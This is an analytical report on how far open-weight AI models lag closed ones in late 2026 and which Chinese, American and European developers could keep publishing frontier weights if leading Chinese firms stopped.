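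The most important recent closures have other explanations. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max everywhere, and still sells access to foreign customers. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and also keeps its weights closed worldwide. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited "both safety and capabilities" and said that Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models. Constantin argues that the AI Act's exemption is built around this split between open weaker models and closed frontier ones. That is only loosely true, because the exemption depends on a model's systemic risk and its licence, and a developer's second-best model can fail either test.

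Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to keep releasing weights in the EU. Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October that open source was Europe's only route to independence, which suggests that the company does not plan to exclude Europeans.

Conflicting rules could still push some developers out of the EU. Zhang Ying sees Chinese developers as caught between European compliance and Chinese export controls. The AI Office can demand documentation of how a developer trained a model with systemic risk, while China's draft catalogue covers methods for training large models. If Beijing treated that documentation as restricted technology, Moonshot would need a Chinese licence to comply with European law, and the automatic licence for open-source releases might not cover confidential documents. The easiest solution would be a clause like Tencent's that excludes the EU from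 the model's licence. Europeans who obeyed the clause would lose access to the newest Kimi, but Moonshot could keep publishing the weights for everyone else.

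## How far open models trail closed ones now

How much users would lose from any of these closures depends partly on how far the best open model already trails the best closed one. In early December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best public closed model on one general index, and roughly five to seven months behind at hacking. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two months to ten, mostly because they measure different things.

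### Lag in months and gap in points

To define the lag exactly, suppose the best open model scores *s* on day *t*, and *T(s)* is the first day on which any public closed model scored at least *s*. Then:

lag = *t* − *T(s)*

The gap in points is the best closed score on day *t* minus *s*.

The lag between open and closed models can grow while the best open model stays the same. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and no open model had beaten Kimi's score.

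On 3 December the gap was 31 points, with the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. This gap doesn't grow just because time passes, but a model's lag does. The lag is therefore smallest on the day the model's weights come out, which is when many estimates measure it.

### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 90% confidence interval for the ECI gap is 7 to 11 points. In October 2025 it had put the averages at three months and about 7 points. The lag seems to have grown a little, but the older estimate covers almost three years and the newer one only five months.

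A four-month lag and an 8-point gap look inconsistent. Epoch estimated this September that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, closed models need about seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9).

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. An open model can pass this test even if its best estimate is a few points lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

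Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, which put it 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on 28 May. Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Kimi's score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was at least six months behind by the strict rule. In late January, four months before the May comparison, OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.2 Pro, with 154.2. That score is within Kimi's uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, so the two could easily count as level under the looser rule.

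The remaining difference, between six months and seven, comes from how fast closed models are improving. A gain of 8 points in six months is a rate of 16 points a year, slightly faster than the long-run trend.

Closed models have improved faster since then. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is nearly 15 points in about six and a half months, or 27 points a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch revises old scores. The score of OpenAI's o3, for example, rose by about three points between the October 2025 and May 2026 analyses. At 27 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of about three and a half months. When closed models improve faster, the lag in months can therefore shrink even if the gap in points stays the same.

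### Other general estimates

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September. It also used data from METR, an independent evaluator, to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By Mozilla's estimate, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

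Tests by the US government's CAISI give longer lags. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which CAISI judged similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long an open model took to overtake each important closed model. They used different benchmarks for different periods, because developers eventually master any popular test. The updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. The researchers conclude that the time roughly halves with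 each generation of models, but this depends on which closed model they start from, since the fall from 8.5 months to six is only about 30%.

Kimi K3, released in July, probably narrowed the lag. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that it cut the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Raschka puts K3's lag on the day its weights came out at 95 days, close to the bottom of that range.

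Extending such a trend very far would be risky. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the falling lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in a straight line to zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the prediction seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

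Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out the open American models that led in 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't measure how far open models trail closed ones.

### Estimates for hacking

The UK's AISI published its estimate of the gap in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models had been catching up.

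AISI has fewer network simulations than narrow tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also get stuck in a long attack because it loses track of its plan.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on a version of its index that covers only cybersecurity. The top open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

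Epoch estimates a longer lag for open models than AISI does, partly because of timing. AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch counted up to mid-October, seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. By the same scores, GLM-5.3 was only about four to six months behind on the day of its release.

The newest estimate comes from AISI's December tests, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot published Kimi's weights almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Open models have therefore kept pace with a large jump in closed models' hacking ability in the spring, although AISI had said in July that its results could not predict whether they would.

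### Why the estimates differ

Evaluators can disagree widely even about a single model's lag. The table shows how many months DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were behind closed models at release. The figures in the first row are from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applies the definition of lag given above to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
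|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Overall abilities (CAISI) | about 8 | about 6 |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | about 5 | about 4 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | more than 7 | almost 7 |

DeepSeek's model was closer to the frontier than Z.ai's on the general index, but further behind in the government tests. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and that its own estimate may therefore understate the lag.

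The measured gap may depend heavily on whether a benchmark's questions are public. The best open models of 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on eight benchmarks with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. These figures measure how long an open model took to match each score a closed model had already reached. Some of the private tests were not fully private, and the clearest leaks would have helped closed models, so the 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high.

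Open models may be further behind at ordinary work too. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open ones struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they chose. They attribute their preference partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models, which open weights don't include.

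The lag also varies by task, so a single average may not match the lag that a hospital, a programmer or a security team faces. In September Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general indices in July, but The Decoder reported that Chinese open models were still well behind the leading American models at hacking.

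All these estimates compare public models, but closed developers often have better ones that they haven't released. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. Open models therefore probably trail the best private models by months more than they trail the public ones. Open developers also wait before publishing, but Moonshot and Z.ai have recently waited only a few weeks.

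A few other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities because it ran them through outside hosts and did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. Evaluators often use such hosts to keep private questions away from the developer, but a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

The three-month estimate is probably too short for most demanding uses. It comes from a general index, which understates the lag because developers train models for benchmarks and keep some models unreleased. Four to seven months is more plausible for hacking, where two institutions got similar results with different tests.

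### How much of the lag depends on one developer

Every figure for the open frontier describes the best open model at the time, whoever made it, so a steady four-month lag can come from several developers taking turns in the lead or from one that no other open developer can match. The leader changes often. GLM-5.2 led in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Raschka's index in December.

Raschka also measured the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. It scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. Without any Chinese weights, the lag on this index would have been almost six months instead of three. If only Kimi K3.1 Pro had been missing, the lag would have been between 93 and 177 days, depending on how the best remaining Chinese model scored.

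Even this comparison is of little use for predicting what would happen if Moonshot closed its next model. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, so another developer's model would have to score above 337 to advance the open frontier. That developer might also find it harder to improve without new weights and technical reports from Moonshot to learn from, and measurements of today's models can't show how much harder.

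## Other Chinese developers that could take over

If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Moonshot could take over at once, because it already makes the best open model. Z.ai's models are about as good as DeepSeek's, and MiniMax has promised to release the weights of a model that may beat both. But whatever stopped DeepSeek and Alibaba might well stop these three too.

### How the candidates compare

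In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Questions that are private or have withheld answers now make up 60% of the index, so developers should find it harder to train their models for the test.

The table uses the latest scores from Artificial Analysis, which gives DeepSeek V4.1-Flash a 33. Where a company's score is unconfirmed, the table shows its latest confirmed open-weight flagship, which may not be its newest. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

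| Developer | Open-weight model | Weights published | Score | Compared with DeepSeek | Funding or listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 46 | 13 ahead | private, valued at about $50 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 32 | 1 behind | listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | M3 | by June 2026 | – | – | listed in Hong Kong, worth about $6 billion |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | by October 2026 | 30 | 3 behind | listed in Hong Kong |
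| InclusionAI | Ling 3.1 Flash | autumn 2026 | 30 | 3 behind | part of Ant Group |
| Tencent | Hy3 | 6 July 2026 | – | – | listed in Hong Kong |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash-Chat | 2025 | – | – | listed in Hong Kong |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | June 2025 | – | – | listed in Hong Kong and New York |
| StepFun | – | – | – | – | – |

Alibaba is harder to rank because the score of its best open model, Qwen3.8-Max, is unconfirmed. If Artificial Analysis had tested that model by late October, it scored no more than 32, the highest score among published models at the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, at least 10 points below every other Chinese model with a score, but it is a small model.

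### Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

On 27 October, the best downloadable models were 26 points behind the closed leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Eight days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the gap to 12 points.

Kimi's lead is largest in science. It passed 34% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out scientific research on a computer, compared with 13% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and under 10% for most open models. Moonshot would not fully replace DeepSeek, however, because V4.1-Flash still solved the most tasks of any open model (28%) on FrontierCode 2.0, which counts a coding task as solved only if a project's maintainer would accept the change.

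Moonshot promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November and kept to that date. It has not promised to release the weights of every future flagship model, and it has new investors to satisfy. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had completed a private funding round and was aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. It is about a quarter of Kimi's size, which makes it a more practical substitute for DeepSeek's model. Z.ai has promised to publish the weights of GLM-5.4 too, but has not set a date.

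MiniMax's M4 could be the strongest of all. In MiniMax's own comparison, it beat every other open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks and lost to Kimi K3.1 Pro on the other three. A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum points out that some of these comparisons are uneven. On one coding benchmark, an automatic system scored M4 while people voted on its rivals, and MiniMax's own M3.1-Flash model graded two finance benchmarks. M4 is also well behind the best closed models at long programming tasks, scoring 44.0 on SWE-Marathon against 73.3.

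MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% after it launched M4, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). Investors don't seem to mind the company's promise to publish M4's weights, but they may have been reacting to the model's efficiency on Chinese chips, so the rise is weak evidence of how they would view a decision to stop releasing weights. At the share price in 电脑商情在线's *MiniMax 发布旗舰模型 M4* (2026), the company was worth HK$46.7 billion, roughly an eighth of Moonshot's reported valuation.

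### The other releasers

Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, may have the best reason to keep its models open, because it can earn money from devices that use them. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open models on the previous version of the index until Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On the new version, MiMo-V2.6-Pro is slightly behind DeepSeek's model. Xiaomi is not known to have promised to release the weights of future flagships.

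InclusionAI is a newer developer at this level. It belongs to Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, so it might also stop releasing weights if Alibaba did. Its intentions are unconfirmed as well.

Tencent has the money and computing power to compete, and it recently moved Hy3 to a permissive licence. But like Alibaba, it has a large cloud business that could profit from keeping its flagship model closed.

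Meituan, best known for food delivery, was close to the leaders in December 2025. Its LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 1420 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, against 1427 for Alibaba's best open model and 1426 for DeepSeek's, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI also counted StepFun among more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models. The current positions of Meituan and StepFun are unconfirmed.

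Baidu's chief executive was among China's strongest advocates of closed models before the company released Ernie 4.5 openly. Stanford HAI attributes the change to competition from successful open models. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped releasing open models, that pressure would weaken, and Baidu might return to closed ones.

### Why "second tier" is misleading

DeepSeek and Alibaba are better known abroad than these companies, but they have not usually had the best open model in 2026. The table compares the top open model with DeepSeek's best at three dates. Scores cannot be compared across rows because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

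| Date | Top open model | Its score | DeepSeek's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 52 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 51 | 44 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 33 |

The April scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores are from its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). MiniMax-M3 scored 44 in June, the same as DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July, Kimi K3 took the lead, six points ahead of GLM-5.2. Reuters reported that Moonshot described it as the world's largest open-weight model. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

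Moonshot and Z.ai were also improving about as fast as OpenAI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 fitted trend lines to each company's ECI scores in July and found gains of 16.2 points a year for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. If these trends continue, both Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic announced it. But each trend line is based on only a few models, so the date could easily be wrong by months.

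Alibaba's small models would be the hardest to replace. Stanford HAI notes that companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship, while Alibaba has the resources to maintain models of many sizes. Qwen3.8 27B is the only one of the 11 open models in the Artificial Analysis comparison with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The next smallest, from Nvidia, has 120 billion and scores only 14. Z.ai also publishes the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, but a programmer who needs a good model for a laptop would have far fewer choices without Qwen.

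Size also limits how well Moonshot could replace DeepSeek. At four bits per weight, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 GB and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash about 276 GB. An organisation whose machines can only just hold V4.1-Flash would have to buy much more hardware or settle for a model weaker than Kimi. Ling 3.1 Flash is almost the same size as V4.1-Flash and scores three points lower.

### What they take from DeepSeek and Alibaba

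The successors had some help in reaching this level. *GLM-5 Scales Up* explains that Z.ai built GLM-5, its flagship from early 2026, with DeepSeek sparse attention, a method that DeepSeek had published. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek's method first picks out the most relevant earlier tokens and compares each token only with those. If the model picks 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, the main comparison takes a fiftieth of the work, although picking them also takes some computation.

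GLM-5, which Z.ai built using DeepSeek's design, scored 50 on the version of the index then in use. That was three points above the previous open leader, Kimi K2.5, and put GLM-5 ahead of DeepSeek's own models.

DeepSeek also influenced how other developers build mixture-of-experts models. The models it released in December 2024 and January 2025 divided the network into many small parts, called experts, and kept some of them active for every token. Stanford HAI calls this version of the design particularly effective.

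Other developers could keep using both designs if DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, because the designs are already public. But they would not have access to DeepSeek's later inventions unless it kept publishing technical reports.

Moonshot and MiniMax would probably lose less than Z.ai. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training its own Kimi K3 further. According to Guangming Online, Moonshot says its own architecture and training methods raised K3's computing efficiency by 250%. MiniMax designed its own form of sparse attention for M4, which cuts the memory needed per token of context to a quarter of the previous version's. It also uses its own reinforcement learning algorithm.

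None of the three is known to need Qwen's or DeepSeek's weights as a base for its flagship. Smaller developers and national programmes that start from Qwen would be much worse off.

The leaders also share hosting software. DeepSeek's code for Huawei's chips can help other companies run their own models on those chips. A cloud company can also probably reuse part of the software it wrote for one model to host another that uses the same kind of attention. An unfamiliar model may take longer to spread. Artificial Analysis lists almost 30 services that offer GLM-5.3, but only four for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and one, InclusionAI, for Ling 3.1 Flash.

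### Why Chinese closures would tend to come together

Five companies have good open models, so if one stopped releasing weights, another could continue. But they share several of the reasons behind their release decisions, so they could also stop together.

All the companies in the table above answer to the same government, so an order from the Ministry of Commerce could apply to every one of them. They also face similar safety concerns, because their models became good at hacking at about the same time. In the six weeks from late October, Moonshot cut hacking data from a flagship, Alibaba withheld one, Z.ai and MiniMax delayed weights, and DeepSeek published its conditions. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Ma that the companies had started this round of tighter rules themselves. The timing is only weak evidence that they would all close together, since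 only Alibaba has withheld a flagship without promising to release it later.

The chip shortage also affects all of them. MiniMax reports that it was short of several kinds of chip during most stages of M4's development, particularly high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies a chip with data, which it says is relatively scarce in China. M4 runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) also reports that M4 supports Chinese chips. A production problem at Huawei could therefore slow DeepSeek and its possible successors at once, though it would be more likely to delay their next models than to make them withhold weights.

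The start-ups also need revenue from the same kinds of customers as Alibaba. MiniMax and Z.ai have public shareholders, and Moonshot soon may. If Alibaba earned much more from Qwen4-Max than from its open flagship, investors would probably ask the start-ups why they still released the weights of their best models.

To see how much a shared cause matters, suppose each of the five leading developers has a 30% chance of closing within a year. This number is invented and is used only for comparison.

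- If the five decisions are independent, then even after DeepSeek and Alibaba have closed, the chance that Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all close too is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.
- Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a government order that closes all five. Each company's total chance of closing is still 30%, so without an order it must be about 22%. The chance that DeepSeek and Alibaba both close is then about 14.4%, and the chance that all five close is about 10%. If the first two have closed, the other three have therefore closed as well in about 70% of cases.

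The second figure is so much higher because two closures are a sign that there may have been an order. If DeepSeek and Alibaba had clearly closed for commercial reasons, the risk to the others would be much closer to the first figure.

### Which triggers leave a successor

The table sorts the triggers by how many Chinese developers each would affect.

| Trigger | Who it would affect | Could another Chinese developer take over? |
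|---|---|---|
| Beijing ends automatic export licences | all developers of listed technology | no, if officials refused every application |
| American sanctions on one company | that company, such as Moonshot | yes |
| A broad American ban on Chinese models | all of them, mainly through American customers and hosts | not for American businesses |
| The search for revenue | one company at first, perhaps others later | yes, at least for a time |
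| A serious misuse incident | the developer of the model involved | yes, unless Beijing restricted everyone |
| A company's own safety threshold | that company | yes, if its rivals accepted more risk |
| European regulation | any developer that finds the rules too costly, within the EU | yes, if another accepted the rules |

Chinese successors are therefore most useful when a single company stops releasing frontier weights for its own reasons. They would help with Alibaba's closure of Qwen4-Max, for instance, or if DeepSeek decided to hold back V4.1-Pro.

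Beijing could also block only some releases, by refusing licences to models above the reported limit of 2 trillion parameters. That would affect M4 and the successors to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not models the size of GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ling 3.1 Flash. Chinese companies could keep publishing new models, but they would have to improve these smaller ones by about 14 points just to match the Kimi model that people can already download.

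## Companies outside China that could take over

If every Chinese developer stopped releasing weights at once, Amazon would be the company best placed to release the leading open-weight models. It published its first, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. As of 3 December, Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model. Until October, no company outside China was close to matching the best Chinese open-weight models. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam, both released that month, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

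### How the candidates compare

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with five other open-weight models from outside China. Amazon ran many of the tests itself, but both sets of scores in the table come from independently run leaderboards for professional work. AutomationBench-AA gives a plain score, while Briefcase-AA gives an Elo rating based on how often a model beats others in direct comparisons. The first row shows the best Chinese open model, and the last row shows a leading closed model. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

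| Developer | Model | Parameters (active) | Licence | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | – | 73.3 | 1672 |
| Amazon | Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | Amazon's own | 70.0 | 1615 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | – | – | 57.8 | 1347 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta's own | 49.7 | 1281 |
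| Reflection AI | Beam | 501 billion (23 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 48.5 | 976 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 45.6 | 1527 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | – | – | 3.0 | 879 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | closed | 76.4 | 1783 |

On the usual Elo scale, Kimi's 57-point lead means it would beat Ergo in about 58% of comparisons, while Fable 5.2 would do so in about 72%.

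In Amazon's wider results, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, but Ergo won on all three of Amazon's internal ones, which use tasks from the company's own businesses. Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of training and considers the internal benchmarks the most objective measure. The difference may mean that Kimi's public scores are inflated. But the team that built Ergo knows what Amazon's work looks like, so the internal tests probably favour its model.

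Ergo's lead over the other American models is much smaller on a third leaderboard, the Agent Arena Index. It scored 1,108, four points more than Inkling 2 Small, and came fourth among open models, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Inkling 2 Small is stronger than Ergo in general chat.

It is hard to say which model from outside China ranks second, because Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4 each beat the other on six of the twelve tests in Amazon's table. Inkling was mostly better at writing software, and Mistral at science and automation. GLM-5.3 beat Mistral Large 4 on eleven of the twelve tests. Lambert gave Mistral's model a higher index score in October (38) than Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 (32), but the two scores may come from different versions of the index.

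Inkling 2 Small is the closest replacement for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The two are almost the same size, and Inkling scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). If that score is from the new version of the index, Inkling is two points behind DeepSeek's model and 15 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thinking Machines Lab's own results show Inkling slightly behind DeepSeek's model at most coding tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, Inkling solved 25.4% of the tasks, while DeepSeek's model solved 28.5%.

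Nvidia is much further behind. Nemotron 3 Ultra came last among the open models on every test in Amazon's table, though it did tolerably on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, scoring 78.7 against Kimi's 89.0. Its weakness is long tasks that a model has to complete by itself, which many customers now want open models to do.

Amazon's comparison leaves out OpenAI, Google and Arcee, an American start-up. OpenAI published gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given in October, lists no later OpenAI release in a timeline of key open models. Google publishes the Gemma models, which are small enough to run on modest hardware. Arcee published Trinity Large, which has about 400 billion parameters, in January 2026. The three companies' current scores on these tests are unconfirmed, but none of their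 open models is known to be near the open frontier.

### Companies that hold back their best models

OpenAI and Google could take over the open frontier immediately if they wanted to. Ergo is only as good as closed models were in June, so either company could beat it by releasing the weights of a flagship model the company has already replaced. Neither is known to be planning this. Both sell access to their best models, and even an older one, free to download, would compete with their cheaper services.

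Meta belongs in the same group because it publishes an older model and keeps its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier on the day of its release in 2024, compared with 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Amazon, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines seem to publish the weights of their best models, though some of them have kept models closed before. Ergo is the first model from a research team Amazon set up 11 months earlier, and Amazon's previous Nova models were closed, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Mistral kept its Medium 3 model closed in 2025. It also announced Mistral Large 4 before releasing the weights, although Amazon listed it as open-weight by December.

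Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published two generations of models. The first, Inkling, had 975 billion parameters and came out in July 2026 with full weights. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available. Inkling 2 Small is smaller but better. Its name suggests that a larger Inkling 2 is coming, but the company has not confirmed whether it will publish that model's weights.

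Nvidia also publishes its main models, so the obstacle to its taking over is their capability. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, Nvidia would have only ageing DeepSeek models to use in training Nemotron.

### What each company gains from openness

Amazon earns money when customers run a model on its cloud, even if they could have downloaded it. It charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for its open-weight model Ergo. It also sells time on its own chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo produces 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's newest chip, compared with more than 400 on the standard service. A customer who downloads the weights can't get that speed without the chip. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it is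 unclear how easy the model will be to run elsewhere at first, although it works with the most popular hosting software.

*AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had also asked Amazon for an open-weight model from an American provider. A Chinese halt would probably increase that demand. But similar advantages did not stop Alibaba, another cloud company, from withholding Qwen4-Max's weights. Amazon might do the same once it had a model good enough to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and one release is little evidence of what it would do then.

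Nvidia has the most durable reason to support open weights. Companies that run downloaded models need chips, and Nvidia can sell them chips no matter who trained the model. In July it signed a letter with Microsoft, IBM and others endorsing open-weight models (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). It has also invested in Reflection. Nvidia would have little reason to stop publishing, but it doesn't need Nemotron to be the best open model as long as someone's open model keeps people buying hardware.

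Reflection wants to sell to businesses that now use Chinese models. Its chief executive told Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open". The company trained Beam to use few tokens, since a model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper if it needs fewer tokens per task. For example, fixing a bug would cost three cents with a model that needs 30,000 tokens at $1 per million, but two cents with one that needs 10,000 tokens at $2 per million.

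A lack of money is the most likely thing to stop Reflection. It ran one stage of Beam's training on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). That is about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $21 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence lets any cloud company sell the model without paying Reflection, and Reflection's own hosted service was still free in October. Reflection therefore has the same problem as Moonshot, but does not yet have Moonshot's users or licence fees.

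Thinking Machines has a product that fits open weights better. It runs Tinker, a service on which customers adapt models to their own needs, and Constantin reports that it built Inkling for companies to fine-tune. Customers may be more willing to pay for fine-tuning if they can keep the resulting weights. Safety testing could delay the company's releases, however. It launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November with closed weights and planned to publish them the following week, after outside testers had finished. Amazon counted the model as open-weight by 1 December. If a later, stronger model failed such tests, Thinking Machines might offer it only through Tinker.

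Mistral, a French company, can appeal to European businesses and governments that don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers and so have a particular reason to want weights they can run themselves. It is the only company in the table based outside the United States and China, so it could keep publishing weights if the US government stopped American companies from doing so. It might still withhold the weights of its largest model to earn more from the model, as it did with Medium 3.

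OpenAI and Google benefit less from openness. A small open model can attract programmers who later pay for a closed one, so the two companies have a reason to keep releasing models like Gemma, but not to release their flagships. Competition from Chinese open models gives closed developers another reason to release weights, but they would lose that reason if the Chinese releases stopped.

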